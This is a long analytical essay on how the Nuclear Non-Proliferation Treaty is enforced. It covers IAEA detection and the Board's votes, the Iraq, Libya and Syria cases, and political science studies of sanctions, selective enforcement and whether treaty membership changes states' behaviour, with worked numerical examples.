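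The effect of the strikes on Iran on other members probably depends on how much those members are suspected. Japan has little reason to fear an attack on its Rokkasho plant, partly because it has a clean record with inspectors. The strikes may even make inspections more valuable to Japan, since an unexplained trace of uranium now looks more dangerous to the state that has to explain it. A government already under suspicion gains less from showing inspectors its declared plants if its enemies may bomb them regardless, and it is the kind of member whose plants the others most need to see.

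The attackers' allies have also suffered some of the consequences. On 16 November Iran's foreign ministry said inspectors would stay out of the nuclear sites as long as the war lasted. Two days later the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he did not know where Iran's enriched uranium was or what condition it was in.

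## How cheating is detected and punished

The NPT specifies no penalty for violations. When a member seems to be cheating, IAEA staff, the agency's Board of Governors, the UN Security Council and individual governments each decide whether to take the matter further. In Iraq, Libya and Syria, routine inspections did not uncover the secret nuclear programmes.

### From declaration to sanctions

| Step | Who decides | Where it can stop |
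|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state itself | The state leaves a plant or some material off its list |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors, within limits the state has accepted | Inspectors see only declared sites, or the state keeps them out |
| Finding | The IAEA's director general and staff | They report an unanswered question and not a breach |
| Board vote | A majority of the votes cast by 35 governments | The Board asks for more cooperation, or criticises the state without declaring a breach |
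| Security Council | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto from the permanent five | A permanent member vetoes a measure, or nobody proposes one |
| National measures | Each government for itself | The government values the violator as an ally or a customer |

Inspectors check a state's list partly by sampling. Suppose a store holds 500 fuel items, and the state has taken the ten it needs for a bomb and put dummies in their place. If inspectors test n items at random, their chance of missing all ten dummies is about

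(1 − n/500)^10.

Testing 34 items leaves an even chance of missing the theft, and testing 103 cuts that to one in ten. The chance of a miss is q in Verdier's model, and the agency can lower it by working harder. Testing more items at the declared store does not help the agency detect cheating at a plant that the state never declared.

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection of a suspect site, but its inspectors cannot enter unless the state lets them in. It has demanded one against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993.

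Under the usual safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state to the Security Council without proof of a bomb programme, if the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no material. But it often holds back. In 2004 South Korea disclosed experiments that had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board called the failure to report them a serious concern, but did not declare "non-compliance", the formal term for a breach. It was similarly lenient when undeclared experiments in Egypt came to light soon afterwards. These decisions were defensible, because the quantities were tiny and both governments cooperated. But both were also friends of the United States, and other members must have noticed.

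A finding of non-compliance need not lead to immediate referral. The Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but took fifteen months to refer the case. A resolution in June 2026 still did not refer it, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

Governments can also act alone at any stage. American laws from the late 1970s require the president to cut off certain aid to countries that trade in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside the rules, though presidents can usually waive the penalty.

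### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in buildings there that the inspectors did not visit, and Iraq built a larger enrichment plant at Tarmiya. American aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was.

After the war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to reveal its programme and gave the IAEA much stronger search powers. Iraq at first denied having a programme. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying enrichment equipment and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July the Board declared Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding.

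After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash effort to extract bomb-grade uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. The bombing stopped the effort, but the searches missed it. Inspectors learned of it only in 1995, when the man who had run Iraq's weapons programmes defected. Theft of declared fuel was the one kind of cheating that the old inspections could catch. Even so, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) quotes a judgement that the agency could not count on noticing such a theft in less than about six months.

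### Libya

Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 and bought much of its secret programme from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. The network supplied centrifuges, uranium gas and drawings of a warhead. IAEA inspectors visited Libya's declared research reactor but discovered none of this. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya was already in secret talks with the two governments, and in December it announced that it would give up the programme.

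The inspectors then traced Libya's equipment to its suppliers and gave other governments evidence against Khan's other customers. Libya turned out to be far from building a bomb, with most of the centrifuges it had ordered still undelivered. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council for information only and praised its cooperation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year.

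Leniency toward states that confess to cheating gives others a reason to confess, but Libya later became a discouraging example. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, and killed him. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it.

### Syria

Israel destroyed the reactor at Dair Alzour in September 2007, but neither Israel nor the United States shared evidence about it with the IAEA until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium in the soil. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, an explanation the agency thought unlikely, and refused further visits.

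The agency never demanded a special inspection. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and in June the Board found Syria in non-compliance. Only 17 of the 35 members voted for the finding, but it passed because 6 voted against and the 11 abstentions did not count. Russia and China voted against it, and the Security Council took no action. Inspectors first saw the nuclear material that Assad's government had hidden almost nineteen years after the bombing, once that government had fallen.

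All three governments cheated where inspectors were not looking, and outsiders discovered it through a war, a smuggling investigation and spying. The Additional Protocol would have made hiding harder in each case, but inspectors would still have needed intelligence to know roughly where to ask to go.

### Why the superpowers could afford to enforce the treaty

Punishment also hurts the states that impose it. Sanctions reduce their trade, and pressure on a friend can end an alliance. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, try to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted these losses together while they were enemies.

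Coe and Vaynman combine two accounts of the NPT, as a grand bargain that most states join freely and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. They argue that the bargain and the coercion depend on each other. A few states want the bomb whatever others do, so someone must coerce them, but the superpowers can manage this only if the rest comply willingly.

Made-up numbers can illustrate a simplified version of the game-theoretic model. Suppose that keeping one determined state from getting the bomb is worth 3 to each superpower, and that coercing it costs 4. Neither superpower will act alone, but both gain if they split the cost, since each then bears a cost of 2 for a benefit of 3. A superpower that acts alone also risks losing the state to its rival, which could offer the state arms or protection.

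Now suppose that each superpower can spend 10 on enforcement, enough for five states at 2 each. If five governments are determined to have the bomb, the superpowers can stop them all. If six are, one succeeds, and two of its neighbours that were content without the bomb may now want one too. The superpowers would then have to stop seven states with enough money for five. A small fall in willing compliance can therefore do more damage than it first appears to.

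Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents on the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or failed to comply. The superpowers usually pressured these states and did not help them. In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed this, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test. South Africa still went on to build bombs, so cooperation delayed an open test but did not stop the programme.

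According to the theory, the superpowers began to collude after France and China showed them how independent a nuclear-armed ally could become. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this. He thinks the main Soviet worry was always West Germany, and that the superpowers turned to non-proliferation because each could by then destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe. On this view, non-proliferation was partly a result of better relations. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, asks how the theory fits earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the agency in the 1950s.

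These objections concern the origins of the collusion, and Coe and Vaynman could concede much of them without giving up their account of enforcement. Nuti's more damaging objection is that both superpowers ignored some nuclear programmes when they had more urgent aims. The Soviet Union had disliked India's criticism of the treaty in the late 1960s, fearing that West Germany would copy it. But it did not criticise India's 1974 test, because West Germany had by then accepted the treaty and a nuclear India might help balance China. The United States made similar exceptions for Israel and Pakistan. Nuti also complains that the model divides the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, which leaves no place for a country like Japan that could build a bomb but has not.

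The theory is probably right that shared enforcement was less burdensome and needed many willing members. It is less convincing about which states the superpowers would punish.

### Sanctions that work before a programme starts

Sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because the threat of sanctions has already deterred the states they would hurt most. The study combines statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

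Suppose twenty governments consider building a nuclear bomb, and fifteen of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. If the threat of sanctions is believable, those fifteen never start. The other five start anyway, and sanctions stop one of them. Anyone who looks only at imposed sanctions will count one success in five, although the policy stopped sixteen of the twenty governments.

Miller finds that after Congress made the threat of American penalties credible in the late 1970s, fewer states started nuclear weapons programmes, and those that did were inward-looking governments with little to lose from the penalties. South Korea and Taiwan had begun theirs earlier, so they may have underestimated the danger, and American pressure worked on both. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, adds cases on Pakistan, Iran and France to show how Washington can compel a government to reverse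 a programme.

Nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start, so the argument depends on a fair statistical comparison. Treaty membership and export controls also grew in the late 1970s, and both could have discouraged the same governments. The finding that dependent states in particular held back is better evidence that the sanctions had an effect, although a state that depends on American protection also has less need for its own bomb.

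A threat of sanctions also needs a believable promise to lift them when the violator stops. Miller (2019) recommends lifting sanctions faster after a bargain and putting nuclear aims ahead of other disputes with the same state. The United States did nearly the opposite with Iran in 2018, when it restored sanctions while the 2015 deal's limits were still working.

### Violations that the United States hid

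The threat Miller describes works only if someone detects the violation and is willing to say so. Carnegie and Carson ask why the United States, the treaty's strongest supporter, sometimes kept quiet about programmes it had found.

In their model, an enforcer sees that state A has broken the rules, and state B does not. B gains b from arming, and a further d if A has armed too, because B would then need to defend itself. B values keeping the rules at v. It stays honest if it thinks A is honest, and arms if it knows A has armed, when

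b < v < b + d.

Suppose complying is worth v = 4 to B, while arming is worth b = 2 if its neighbour A has complied and d = 3 more if A has armed. B prefers to comply if it knows A has complied, and to arm if it knows A has armed, because arming is then worth 5. If B only suspects A, it will comply as long as it puts the chance that A has armed below two-thirds, because at that chance arming is also worth 4 (2 + 3 × 2/3).

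If the enforcer can make A stop cheating, it should expose A, since B will see the rules work. If A will not stop and exposure would lead B to arm too, the enforcer does better to hide what it knows. B might arm because it now sees A as a threat, or because it learns that rule-breaking is common and less disgraceful than it had thought.

Carnegie and Carson examined thirteen cases, using declassified documents to judge what American officials expected at the time. They sorted the cases by whether officials thought the cheating state would give way and whether officials feared other states would copy it.

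| What American officials expected | What Washington did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The state would not give way, and others might copy it | Hid the programme | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
| The state would not give way, but others were unlikely to copy it | Publicised it | Argentina, Brazil |
| The state would probably give way | Publicised it | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria, Iraq after 1990 |

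The evidence is strongest for Israel. In 1969 Henry Kissinger wrote that public knowledge was "almost as dangerous as possession itself", and that September President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons. American officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet protection or reject the treaty. With South Korea, an ally that Washington expected to persuade, officials leaked what they knew to newspapers and spoke quietly to suppliers. Publicity about Brazil annoyed both Brazil and Argentina and helped push them into cooperating with each other, but it did not change Brazil's policy.

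The fit is impressive, but officials who did not want to press a useful partner had a reason to conclude that pressure would fail. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not allies. That is true, but in the 1980s the United States was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran. Four of the five hidden programmes also belonged to countries then outside the NPT. Only Iraq was a member, and its secrecy concerned a promise that other members were relying on.

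In the model, hiding violations can also lead a state to arm against an honest neighbour. Suppose half of all neighbours like A would cheat, and the enforcer can stop half of those. It exposes the ones it can stop and hides the rest. When B hears nothing, there is a one-in-three chance that A has a secret programme, and B still complies. If nine in ten would cheat and the enforcer could stop only one in five of them, the chance would be 88 per cent. B would then arm after hearing nothing, even if A were honest. An inspectorate that reports whatever it finds would avoid this. Carnegie and Carson suggest that such fears may help explain why governments gave the IAEA more power after 1990.

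### A good treaty record as protection

Some states escape punishment even after their violations are known. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* attributes this to governments judging a violator by the other agreements it has joined. A state with many non-proliferation commitments looks easier to persuade, and less dangerous if persuasion fails.

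Kaplow turned each state's memberships in 22 agreements into a score, using a method that political scientists use to place legislators by their votes. In its standard form, the log-odds that a state joins treaty j are

β_j θ − α_j,

where θ is the state's score, α_j measures how demanding the treaty is, and β_j how well it separates supporters of non-proliferation from doubters. This is better than counting treaties, because some agreements are open to only a few states and some reveal more than others. The scores contain a surprise. The United States, the main enforcer, ranked 27th in 1990 and had fallen to 111th by 2010, as other states joined more agreements and it did not.

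The study then examined every pair of states between 1957 and 2001 in which one had a weapons programme or a bomb, counting each pair once a year, and recorded whether the other threatened or imposed sanctions. Sanctions appeared in about 0.6 per cent of the 30,652 observations. A score one point higher cut the odds of sanctions by about 40 per cent. Among pairs with a real risk of sanctions, moving from a low score (one standard deviation below average) to a high one lowered the chance by about nine percentage points. Higher scores also made governments less likely to consider a military attack.

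NPT membership had the opposite effect. With the score held constant, the odds of sanctions were almost eight times as high for a member with a weapons programme as for a non-member with one. A score about four points higher would cancel this difference. Governments apparently treat breaking a promise as worse than never making one, as Verdier's penalties for cheating require.

The evidence on sanctions comes from only 11 target states, and the evidence on attacks from 15 pairs. Kaplow found no clear result when counting only attacks that took place. The years studied end before most states had an Additional Protocol, so the results are limited evidence of whether accepting one now protects a violator. The score may partly measure friendship with the West, though the study controls for alliances with nuclear powers and for voting in the UN. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter in Kaplow's book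 *Signing Away the Bomb*, keeps the main conclusion.

### Does uneven punishment weaken commitment?

If cheating is punished unevenly, a member that thinks the NPT unfair might conclude that it could cheat without being punished, or it might stop helping to punish others.

Verdier's equations show why the first is possible. In the worked example, a state with a rivalry of 4 was just willing to comply when every cheat caught would suffer a penalty of 3. If it expects only half of those caught to be punished, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and the state prefers to cheat. Kaplow (2014) adds that many agreements rest on mutual restraint, so a poor record of compliance should make each member less willing to comply.

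The records do show governments thinking this way. Carnegie and Carson report that a West German chancellor cited a possible Israeli bomb when weighing his own country's options. West Germany still joined the treaty, and so did Japan after India's nuclear test. No member is known to have started a weapons programme because another member's cheating went unpunished. Iraq's programme came closest, but Israel, the country it may have been responding to, was not a member.

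The effect of unpunished cheating on other members probably depends on who is cheating. Most members would gain little from a bomb, and an unpunished violation on another continent does not change that. A member whose rival goes unpunished has a much better reason to reconsider its commitment, whether or not it minds the slow pace of disarmament. A grievance about the bargain would make abandoning that commitment easier to defend at home, but it seems unlikely to be the cause.

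Support for punishing others is easier to observe, in the votes of the IAEA's Board. In 2022, 30 of the 35 members backed a resolution criticising Iran. In June 2025 only 19 voted to find it in breach, with 11 abstaining. This looks like growing reluctance, though the Board's membership changes every year and some governments may have thought that a resolution would help bring on a war. After the failed review conference of May 2026, support rose to 21 votes in June and 23 in September. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*, in The Times of Israel, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany put the September resolution forward. Members that resent the nuclear-weapon states have evidently not stopped voting with them in numbers large enough to change the result.

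The findings of Miller and Kaplow lead to different predictions for the states now most often discussed as future nuclear powers. South Korea, Japan, Germany and Poland depend heavily on the United States, so by Miller's argument sanctions should deter them. But they also have excellent treaty records, and Kaplow's findings suggest they might expect mild treatment if they pursued nuclear weapons. Which factor matters more will depend on what they believe Washington would do, and that has become hard to predict.

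### Superpower cooperation in 2026

Julia Macdonald asked in the 2017 review forum whether Coe and Vaynman's account would still hold after the Cold War, and whether China would want to share the work of enforcement as the Soviet Union had. For a time, both Russia and China seemed willing to. In February 2006 they voted with the United States to report Iran to the Security Council, and they later supported sanctions on Iran and North Korea. In September 2026 both voted against reporting Iran.

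The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* traces the change to several causes. Russia came to rely on Iranian and North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. China became one of Iran's main oil customers and has pressed since 2018 to ease sanctions on North Korea. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which gave Russia and China reason to doubt that it wanted to enforce the rules jointly. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

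In the made-up numbers, a superpower acting alone would have to give up 4 to gain 3, so it would let the violator go. The United States used force against Iran, so it must have valued stopping Iran at much more than 3, or expected to lose less by using force than it did. But it cannot be expected to do the same to every violator, and most governments that once helped with sanctions would not help with bombing.

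In *Working with the Adversary*, a study of past cooperation between great powers, McDonnell (2023) called the near-term prospects for further cooperation "very dim" but saw no reason to think they would stay that way. Russia and China still do not want more nuclear states near their borders, and both reportedly oppose an Iranian bomb, but they are no longer willing to punish a partner. If South Korea or Poland started a weapons programme, Moscow and Beijing would probably call for sanctions at once, and the Security Council's response would depend on whether the United States vetoed them.

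## Whether membership changes behaviour or only attracts the willing

About 185 states have promised under the NPT never to have nuclear weapons, and very few have tried to break the promise. That record would be impressive if many of them had wanted the bomb, but if most never did, joining may only have formalised what their governments had already decided. Political scientists call it screening when a treaty attracts states that would have complied without it. A treaty constrains a member when it changes that member's behaviour. The NPT has probably done both, but it is much easier to show that it constrained at least one state than to say how many.

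### What high compliance proves

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the optimistic view its best-known form. They argue that governments generally keep the treaties they join and that most lapses are not deliberate. Officials don't have the resources to reweigh the pros and cons of every rule every year, so they follow the rules until something important changes. Governments also help to write the treaties they sign, and nobody can bind them without their consent. And most officials think they ought to obey the law. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or skills, or the years it takes to change how an economy works.

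In "On Compliance", Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply. Iraq, in their example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a percentage. They treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption that is useful to people who draft and run treaties.

Weak administration or ambiguous wording can explain some of the NPT's compliance problems. Guinea and Somalia were decades late with their safeguards agreements, more likely because of weak administration than a wish to hide something. Brazil and the EU can disagree in good faith about what Article III requires. But these explanations don't excuse breaking the promise in Article II not to build nuclear weapons. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.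 Any state can also refrain from building them. Vague wording also doesn't explain why North Korea planted trees to disguise what looked like stores of nuclear waste.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts in music funding have done any harm. She compares concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, with concerts in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that an orchestra that can't rehearse will play easier pieces.

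Governments negotiate treaties they expect they can keep, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties were easy to keep. The rate does not measure depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it.

Deeper treaties need heavier punishments, because members gain more by cheating. Suppose two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each would do best by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. Each keeps to the agreement only because the other could go back to high tariffs. In Downs and colleagues' example, a cut of 5 per cent holds if cheating would bring two rounds of punishment. Even permanent punishment could support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

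They find the same pattern in arms control. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number, and the later SALT II agreement allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and its members cheated on purpose. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent, and the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000.

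The NPT's compliance rate is weak evidence that membership changes behaviour, because states with no reactors and no enemies will comply whatever the treaty says. But the same treaty can be a small commitment for Mexico and a large one for Sweden or South Korea, so this objection doesn't settle how the treaty affected the states that had something to give up.

Forecasts are also a poor guide to how much the treaty has changed behaviour. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* cites President John F. Kennedy's 1963 remark that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four states had them in 1963, and nine have them now. But Kennedy was giving a warning, and it may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

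### A treaty about money

To separate screening from constraining, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen* (von Stein 2005) examines a promise that is much easier to observe than a promise not to build bombs. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and similar purposes. In data covering up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for those that hadn't.

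Von Stein compares such figures to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Sick people take it in the hope of a cure, while healthy people decline it to avoid the side effects. Comparing the two groups afterwards confuses the drug's effects with the existing illness of the people who took it. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning the drug at random, but treaty membership is not assigned that way.

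Most of the change came before signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the decline began about four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged countries to drop their restrictions first and sign afterwards.

A researcher can control for whatever is on record, such as a country's wealth. The harder problem is a cause that no one recorded. Von Stein's answer, in simplified form, uses two linked equations. A country signs if

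γz + u > 0,

and it restricts payments if

βx + e > 0.

Here z and x are the recorded facts, and u and e stand for everything else. A government's firm attachment to open markets, which no dataset records, raises u and lowers e, so the two will tend to move in opposite directions among the countries studied. The method estimates how closely they move together and removes that part from the treaty's apparent effect. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein estimated an effect about half as large that faded sooner, and concluded that the legal promise had little power of its own.

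*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005), a mostly technical reply, argues that a treaty that binds should also screen, because a government that doubts it can keep a serious promise won't make one. The finding that willing governments sign first therefore doesn't show that signing has no effect. Simmons and Hopkins add that a country may drop its restrictions because it intends to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the improvement before signature.

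Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without its correction for unrecorded causes. For a country that had last restricted payments a year earlier, the treaty's effect was 16.4 percentage points without the correction and 12.9 with it. The correction therefore explained only a small part of the gap between the two studies. More of the gap came from how each study had allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins compared only similar signers and non-signers, the effect was close to the original estimate.

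It is a little alarming that a choice about how to count years could matter more than the question everyone was arguing about. The NPT has the same problem with timing, along with far fewer cases and far worse data. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined in 1991, so in a dataset it appears as a non-member that disarmed. The dates don't show whether it disarmed in order to join or because its security had improved and its government was about to change. The treaty deserves some of the credit in the first case and hardly any in the second.

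### Members that sought the bomb

At least seven states have worked on nuclear weapons while they were members, or stand widely accused of it.

| Member | What ended the attempt |
|---|---|
| South Korea | American threats and slow technical progress, in 1976 |
| Taiwan | American pressure |
| Iraq | The 1991 war and the searches that followed |
| Libya | An agreement with the United States and Britain in 2003 |
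| Syria | An Israeli air strike in 2007 |
| Iran | Unresolved; Iran denies ever wanting a weapon |
| North Korea | Nothing; it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

Seven out of roughly 185 members is under 4 per cent, and no more than about six were seeking weapons at any one time. This percentage has the weakness Downs and colleagues identified, because most of the 185 would never have sought weapons.

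The list is more useful for testing the two explanations in their pure forms. If the NPT only attracted the willing, none of these states would have joined. Both Koreas joined to get foreign reactors, and South Korea already had a weapons programme. If membership reliably constrained governments, South Korea would have ended that programme when it joined, but it did not.

Members and non-members differed more in results than in intentions. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. CSIS notes that no state has produced them while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because the most determined governments had the most reason to stay out, and it took two air campaigns to stop Iraq and Syria, which were members. Still, members had to hide their weapons work, which slowed programmes such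 as Libya's.

### Comparing like with like

Statistical studies of why states seek nuclear weapons have often included NPT membership as a possible factor, with differing results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of thirteen such studies, six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to separate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect on states from their prior willingness to comply. They first estimate each state's general willingness to bind itself, using its record on about 280 treaties. A state that usually avoids demanding treaties is probably reluctant to join this one too. Kaplow did something similar with 22 non-proliferation agreements, but a score based on the wider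 set is less likely to reflect only a state's nuclear policy.

They then used the estimates, along with other characteristics of each state, to calculate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT in a given year. They compared country-years (one country in one year) between 1970 and 2000, pairing those that looked alike. A year that Argentina spent outside the treaty, for instance, would ideally be paired with a year in which a member had similar wealth, rivals and habits of joining treaties. Matching drops members with no plausible counterpart outside the treaty, so that a perfect record like Luxembourg's doesn't count in the treaty's favour.

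The last step was a logit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes. In outline it has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bN + cX,

where p is the chance that a state pursues nuclear weapons in a given year, N is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, and X stands for the other factors. If b is negative, membership goes with a lower chance even after allowing for everything in X.

For a threatened state of moderate wealth, the model's estimated yearly chance of pursuing weapons was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. Taken on their own, those two figures correspond to a logit coefficient (b) of about −1.8, or odds roughly 84 per cent lower for the member.

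Small yearly risks add up. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance that a non-member begins at some point within ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10 ≈ 50 per cent,

and for a member it is

1 − (1 − 0.0114)^10 ≈ 11 per cent.

Real risks aren't constant, since wars break out and leaders change, so these ten-year figures only give a sense of scale.

Fuhrmann and Lupu offer two explanations for how a treaty without penalties could change its members' behaviour. Inspections make cheating riskier, and a country's nuclear plant operators have reason to press its leaders to comply, because a violation could cut off their fuel. Pressure from industry is a plausible explanation for Japan, where companies concluded in the 1970s that their fuel supply depended on the treaty, but a much less plausible one for Iraq or Libya.

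### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Matching removes only the differences that researchers have measured. A sensitivity test estimates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to account for the result. The test expresses this strength as a multiple, and a value near 1 means the finding is fragile. Fuhrmann and Lupu obtained 3.4 and 6.7. CSIS takes these values to mean that bias from missing variables would have to be quite large to reverse their conclusion.

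A hypothetical example shows what "quite large" means here. Suppose the treaty has no effect and there are two kinds of government. Those that secretly want the bomb have a 12 per cent chance of starting work on it each year, and the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance. To produce annual rates of 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, about 53 per cent of non-members would have to secretly want the bomb, compared with about 6 per cent of members, even though the two groups otherwise looked alike.

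The gap is large but not absurd. A government that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign a promise against it, so staying out of the NPT may have been the best available sign that it wanted one, better than anything in its record on the other treaties. The argument against so large a gap is that many holdouts had other motives. If Carasales was right that Argentina never meant to build a weapon, non-members were a mixed group, and 53 per cent is hard to reach.

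### Few cases and old programmes

Very few states have ever had a weapons programme, and they kept the dates secret. In a thousand member-years, a rate of 1.14 per cent amounts to about eleven years of weapons work, so one undiscovered programme of that length would double the rate. Historians also disagree about when known programmes began and ended, and CSIS cites earlier research in which recoding a few events changed the findings.

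A more awkward problem is that some weapons programmes are older than the treaty. Israel's certainly was, and India had begun preparing for a nuclear explosion before 1970. A study that asks whether a state was pursuing weapons in a given year counts those programmes among the non-members, although they began too early for the NPT to prevent them. At a rate of 6.65 per cent, a thousand non-member-years would include about 67 years of weapons work, and two governments with programmes running from 1970 through 2000 could account for 62 of those.

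The real data are less lopsided. Pakistan and South Africa started their weapons work in the 1970s, outside a treaty they could have joined, so their programmes belong in the comparison. But some of the difference between 6.65 and 1.14 probably arose because states with weapons programmes stayed out of the treaty, rather than because the treaty kept its members from starting them.

The data also stop in 2000, and adding later years would not help much because almost every country had joined by then. Only four states have never joined, and three of those have nuclear weapons. That leaves no comparable non-member to match with a member that is considering nuclear weapons, such as South Korea.

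Matching assumes that one country's membership doesn't affect another's behaviour, yet Sweden's decision depended on whether West Germany renounced the bomb. If West Germany's signature reassured Sweden, it would have done so whether or not Sweden had joined. Suppose that without any treaty a state like Sweden would have had a 10 per cent chance each year of starting a programme, that its neighbours' signatures cut this to 6 per cent, and that its own signature cuts it to 2 per cent. Comparing members with non-members would then show a reduction of four percentage points, although the treaty's full effect was eight.

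Some of the study's errors exaggerate the treaty's effect and others hide part of it, and the two may not cancel out. The estimate's negative sign seems more trustworthy than its size, so it is safer to conclude that membership helped, perhaps a good deal, among states with real enemies than to rely on the figures 6.65 and 1.14.

### Can anyone know?

CSIS considers whether the question can be answered. The ideal experiment would rerun history without the NPT, and the next best would assign membership to countries by lottery. Neither is possible. CSIS borrows the term "fundamentally unidentified questions" from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, for cases where a cause is so tangled up with other things that no available data could isolate its effect.

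The essay describes three kinds of member. The first never wanted the bomb and loses nothing by signing. The second wants it but signs under pressure, or to get nuclear technology, and then finds that inspectors and the threat of sanctions make building it too difficult. In the third, leaders with no interest in the bomb join, and their successors regret it but can't leave without revealing their intentions. The treaty constrains the second and third but doesn't change the behaviour of the first. All three look identical in the data. They also say the same things in public, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to hide it.

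Iran may be an example of the regretful successor. The shah's government joined in 1970, and the revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 inherited the commitment. Such cases are informative in a way that ordinary members are not, because any screening at entry applied to a different government from the one now bound by the treaty. The inherited promise did not stop Iran from cheating, since it hid nuclear work for years. But Iran has stayed in the treaty through two wars and some ten bills to withdraw, and has not tested a weapon. The promise seems to have affected how it pursued its nuclear ambitions more than whether it had them.

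Nobody can count the governments that inspectors deterred, and Miller's study of sanctions has the same difficulty. CSIS concludes that historians may do better than statisticians here by reading what officials wrote when they were deciding. That is probably right, though archives have their own bias because governments declassify files about a bomb they rejected sooner than files about one they are still considering.

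I would not call the effect of membership unidentified. Randomly assigned membership would be the best evidence, but much of what we know about the past rests on less. The documents from Rome and Seoul show ministers changing course under pressure that suppliers had tied to the treaty. At least those two governments were not simply committing to what they would have done anyway.

### Starting and stopping

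Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, treat proliferation as reversible. In their multistate model, a country may begin to pursue weapons, acquire them, or give up, and each move has its own probability and causes. Studies that measure only whether a state has a programme miss what happens after it starts one.

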